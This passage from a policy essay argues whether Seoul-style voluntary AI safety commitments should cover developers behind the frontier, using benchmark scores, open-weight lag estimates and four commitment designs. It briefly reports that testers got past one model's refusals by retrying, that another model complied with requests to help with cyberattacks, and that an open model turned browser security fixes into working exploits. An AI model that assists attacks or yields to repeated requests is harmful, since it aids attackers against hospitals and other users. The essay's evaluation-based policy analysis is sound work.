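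Because the thresholds are fixed, more developers will pass them as computing gets cheaper. If Magic's training computation grew fivefold a year, it would pass the EU threshold in about one year and the California threshold in about two and a half. But the thresholds in all four laws are based only on the number of calculations, so efficiency gains like those Magic claims could make a model much more capable without bringing it closer to a threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model under the EU act, but it would first have to find out what the model could do.

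## Should voluntary commitments include developers far behind the frontier?

Voluntary commitments should probably include developers far behind the frontier, but require very little of them until their models reach a fixed level of ability. Developers behind the frontier reach dangerous abilities later than the leaders, but sometimes only a few months later, and many of them publish their models' weights. But a model weaker than those already available to download adds little risk, and testing it thoroughly wastes a small staff's time. The balance differs between companies, because some of the ten smaller signatories are no longer far behind.

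### How far behind are the smaller signatories?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. It sometimes changes the benchmarks, so only scores from the same version are comparable. The scores in the table all appear to come from version 4.0. GPT-5.2 led with 51 points when that version came out, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Claude Opus 4.8 was leading by 7 June 2026, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). The scores for Naver and Mistral come from Dataconomy's *HyperCLOVA X SEED Think (32B)* and *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)*, and LLMBase's *mbzuai Models* is the source for G42.

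| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 60.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 51 |
| Mistral Small 4 | Mistral AI | 26.9 |
| K2 Think V2 | G42 and partners | 24.1 |
| HyperCLOVA X SEED Think | Naver | 23.7 |

Naver's and G42's models came out within about seven weeks of GPT-5.2 and scored less than half as much. Both are fairly small, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, so they may not show the best that either company could do. MBZUAI (2026), the Abu Dhabi university that made K2 Think V2 with G42 and the chip company Cerebras, described the underlying model as "frontier-class", which seems inconsistent with K2 Think V2's score.

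Cohere's position is clearer on version 5 of the index, which is much harder. Cohere's Command A+ scores 6, while the median for large open-weight models is 23 (Artificial Analysis, *Command A+*). Mistral Small 4 scores 4 (Artificial Analysis, *Mistral*). Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model made generally available in November (Mistral, 2026), scores 26, slightly above the median.

Zhipu and MiniMax are much closer to the leaders. MiniMax M3 scored higher than the best model of six months earlier. On version 4.3 of the index, the leading models scored 53 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash scored 42. Artificial Analysis ranked the full GLM-5.3 higher than Flash. The argument about developers far behind the frontier therefore applies to Naver, G42 and Cohere, and perhaps to Mistral, but no longer to Zhipu or MiniMax.

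Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025 it had estimated the gap at about three months. The gap on Epoch's capabilities index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These averages describe the best open-weight model at each time, so a particular developer may be further behind. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 on Epoch's index in April 2026, a score GPT-5 had reached eight months earlier. The margins of error are several points wide, so this eight-month gap is only a rough estimate, but Cohere's gap must be considerably longer.

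Results for hacking ability are similar. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. One of the two tests was a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's model matched one released five months before it.

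The second test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The institute considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks, and the simulated networks have no defenders.

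Overall, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so the result doesn't show how far open models trail in biology. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at hacking, although GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release. Two closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI said its results didn't predict whether open models would make similar advances.

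### Why include them?

The case for including developers behind the frontier is that their models keep improving. METR wrote its template for companies whose models are harmless now but may not stay that way. Such a company becomes a concern once its models could help someone cause serious harm, even if they still trail OpenAI's.

Naver's small model illustrates how quickly old frontier abilities spread. In mid-2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell just short of Magic's trigger of 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench. About eighteen months later, Naver's model scored well above that threshold, despite trailing far behind the frontier. Its score must be 62.9 per cent, although Dataconomy prints it without the decimal point. The comparison is approximate because the testers may have used different problems.

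A small company can improve suddenly. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Motif, a South Korean start-up with fewer than 30 employees and $17 million in funding, has made by far the best Korean model on the Intelligence Index. Motif never signed the Seoul commitments. Its success supports the idea that small developers catch up, but also shows that governments can't identify them all years in advance. A commitment that any company can join later would cover such developers better than a list drawn up at one summit.

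The second reason to start early is that preparation takes time. AISI makes this argument about defenders, who have a short period to fix their systems before open models match today's closed ones, but it also applies to developers. G42 gave itself twelve months to put its framework fully into operation. If a developer six months behind the frontier began similar work only when a leading developer found a dangerous ability, its own model would reach that ability six months before the safeguards were ready. A developer two years behind would have its safeguards ready a year before they were needed.

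This premise is therefore strongest for Zhipu and MiniMax, and weaker for Cohere and Naver. But even a company two years behind the frontier can only know that it is still that far behind if it keeps measuring its models, which is the cheapest part of a framework.

The third premise, which AISI also states, is that releasing weights spreads an ability permanently. For example, Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that its researchers had used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users, so studying them could reveal a weakness that attackers could still exploit. Zhipu promised at Seoul to set thresholds for abilities like this but has published none.

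Open release also helps defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, quoted in the same article, considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't.

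Both positions are compatible with including open-weight developers in the Seoul commitments, though neither man was discussing those commitments. If Delangue is right, a developer should be able to publish most models after a check, and that check matters more if Papadatos is right. The Firefox attacks support Papadatos's point about speed, since the attacker's whole advantage came from acting before users received the update.

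The last premise is that including smaller developers extends the commitments to more countries. Nine of the ten larger signatories are American, and the tenth is Samsung. If the commitments had covered only those companies, no developer from Canada, France, China or the United Arab Emirates would have promised anything. Some customers choose non-American models because they don't want to depend on American companies. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) describes Cohere, Naver and the Emirati Falcon models as alternatives of this kind. Commitments limited to the larger signatories would not cover these suppliers.

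None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework, so signing is not enough on its own. But a signature does let outsiders ask a developer about what it promised. The Future of Life Institute could ask Zhipu about its missing framework because Zhipu had promised one. Nobody could ask the same of DeepSeek or Motif, which had made no such promise.

### Why leave them out?

The most important objection is that releasing a weaker model adds little marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what already exists. Google DeepMind relies on this argument in its framework. The argument seems even stronger for a developer behind the frontier, because better models are already available.

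The argument depends on how much help a criminal can get from the available models. Suppose researchers rate how much a model can help an unskilled person attack a hospital's computers, on a scale from 0 to 100. The leading company's model could provide 80 points of help, but its filters and monitoring reduce that to 20. The best open-weight model provides 35, and its users can remove any safeguards. Three other companies are each considering releasing a new open-weight model.

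| Help the new model could give | Extra help, compared with the leader's full ability of 80 | Extra help, compared with the 35 already available |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | None | None |
| 55 | None | 20 |
| 80 | None | 45 |

The last column shows that two of the three releases would help criminals considerably, including one whose model is well behind the leader's, although all three look harmless in the middle column. A developer that relies on marginal risk should therefore compare its model with the best *unguarded* model available. Even then, small increases can add up. If one company raises the help available to criminals from 35 to 40 and seven others each add another 5 points, the total reaches 75.

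Current models fit this pattern fairly well. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models could solve reliably, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. Zhipu, unlike Anthropic, can't monitor everyone who uses its model. AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the open models. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals by trying again.

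Tests of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had a similar result. According to The Decoder, the British and American government institutes found that it was well behind the leading US models at hacking but better than GLM-5.2. It complied with requests to help with attacks. An attacker who couldn't get help from the leading models would have good reason to use it.

Marginal risk is a good defence for Cohere, because people could already download much more capable models than Command A+. Mistral can make a similar argument for most of its models. Zhipu can't make this argument about hacking, because GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model of its time, and nobody could download an equally good substitute. Zhipu also can't compare GLM-5.2 to closed models without taking their safeguards into account.

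If a developer's model is far enough behind the frontier to add little risk, that is a reason for running fewer tests, but not for staying out of the commitments altogether. The company can't know that its model adds little risk until it has compared the model with others. It is reasonable to ask the company to at least run that comparison and publish the result.

The second objection is that compliance takes up scarce staff time. Homewood and colleagues concede that external reviews do this, and even one full-time safety employee would be more than 3 per cent of the staff at a company of Motif's size. The objection is serious if every signatory must run trials with dozens of volunteers, but much weaker if they only have to run automatic tests that take a few days or write down who approves a release.

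Another objection is that thin documents lower the standard. If one signatory can comply with a short document that has no thresholds, others may decide they needn't do more. This is close to the concern about meaningless frameworks in the Effective Altruism Forum post.

There is little sign that the smaller companies' documents had this effect. IBM published its document, which has no thresholds, four days before Cohere announced its framework, so it can't have been following Cohere's example. Anthropic and Google DeepMind referred to competitors when they weakened their promises, but the competitors that matter to them are those with similar models, and Naver isn't one. Including developers behind the frontier makes headline counts less informative, but readers can look at what each document contains.

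The last objection is that a company gets credit for signing even if it does nothing afterwards. Jimmy Pham of The Midas Project made this complaint about broken promises, and the six smaller signatories without frameworks are good evidence for it. However, it applies to companies of any size. Excluding small developers would also punish Naver and G42, which published frameworks as promised, because Mistral and Inflection AI did not. To avoid giving credit for signing alone, governments could instead list a company only after it publishes a framework, and delist it if it withdraws the framework or removes its thresholds.

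### Four ways to design the commitment

Magic and Mistral are useful cases because they differed greatly in 2024. Magic was building coding models and had a policy by July, while Mistral had no policy and was publishing the weights of general-purpose models. The table shows what each company would have had to do that year under four designs for voluntary commitments.

| Design | Magic | Mistral AI |
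|---|---|---|
| One promise for all, as at Seoul | If it had signed in May, a full framework by February 2025 | A full framework by February 2025 |
| Duties that grow with capability | Cheap tests and published scores, with full evaluations if a coding model reached the limit | The same tests, probably followed by full evaluations before it released Large 2 |
| Separate light commitment | A short statement with test scores and a named contact | The same, with a check before each release of weights |
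| Law with a size threshold | Nothing | Almost certainly nothing |

The Seoul design is simple, which makes it easy to check whether each company published a framework by the single deadline. But most of the duties cover only frontier models, so Mistral could be expected to publish a framework and still argue that it didn't have to test Large 2 before releasing it in July 2024. As written, the commitment was too demanding for companies with harmless models, yet a company whose models were becoming dangerous could avoid it too easily.

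METR's template is the main example of duties that grow with capability. It was published too late to apply in the summer of 2024, but a similar rule would have been possible then. Reaching any one of the template's limits triggers its duties, and Mistral Large 2 would probably have reached at least one, because they are set below the best results of early 2024. Mistral would then have had to evaluate the model thoroughly and, before training a much larger one, get an outside organisation to approve a written argument that the next model would be safe. This would have been a heavy burden for a company with fewer than 100 employees.

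The full measures may also come to apply to too many developers as models improve. By 2026, even Naver's 32-billion-parameter model had passed the coding score that the template gives for a leading model of 2024. If the limits never changed, almost every signatory would have to take the full measures. The template partly solves this by letting developers compare their model with one that has already been tested, much as G42's framework does. That comparison should be enough for most weaker models.

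A separate, lighter commitment would take less work to meet. No organisation seems to have proposed one for the Seoul signatories, so the version in the table is only an illustration. It could be two pages long and require the company to publish a few scores, name the person responsible for releases and report once a year. Even a company of 30 people could manage this, so companies would have little excuse for publishing nothing.

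The weakness of a separate, lighter commitment for developers behind the frontier is that someone must later persuade each company to sign the full one, just when doing so has become more burdensome. Mistral, for example, could describe its models as frontier AI to customers while staying on the list for developers behind the frontier. Under a single commitment with growing duties, a company would instead take on more duties automatically when it reached a fixed score.

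The fourth design leaves out small companies and relies on law for large ones. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a version that would cover only developers that build models using more than 10²⁵ calculations in training and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, issue a risk report every six months and work with an independent evaluator. A government agency could seek penalties against developers that didn't carry out the required tests.

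This design would have imposed no requirements on Magic, whose July 2026 model used about a fifth of the computation limit. Mistral Large 2 might have passed that limit, but Mistral had fewer than 100 employees and is very unlikely to have met either financial condition. The design deliberately exempts such companies because annual certification and outside evaluation could overwhelm them.

Training computation is an increasingly poor measure of danger. Epoch AI estimated that Zhipu's GLM-4, from June 2024, took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, though this figure is speculative because it assumes the model has 200 billion parameters. GLM-5, from February 2026, probably took less than 10²⁵, yet it scores 17 points higher on Epoch AI's index than GPT-4o, one of the leading models of 2024. A threshold of 10²⁵ calculations might therefore have covered GLM-4 but missed GLM-5, the more capable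 model.

Anthropic says dangerous models may take less computation to train over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. It also wants regulators to hold covered models with equal capabilities to the same standards. But a small developer's equally capable model wouldn't be covered, so those standards might not apply to it. Voluntary rules can have a similar gap. According to The Next Web, the White House's framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models leaves out open-source ones.

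A single promise with growing duties seems the best of the four designs for a voluntary commitment, because the duties depend on the ability that makes a model dangerous. Law can add penalties for the largest companies without replacing the promise. An open-weight developer must run the tests before it publishes the weights. Under this promise, Cohere could probably have cleared Command A+ by comparing it with a stronger model that testers had found harmless without safeguards. Zhipu would have needed the same kind of evidence about hacking before it released GLM-5.2, and if no suitable model existed for comparison, it would have had to run the full evaluation itself.
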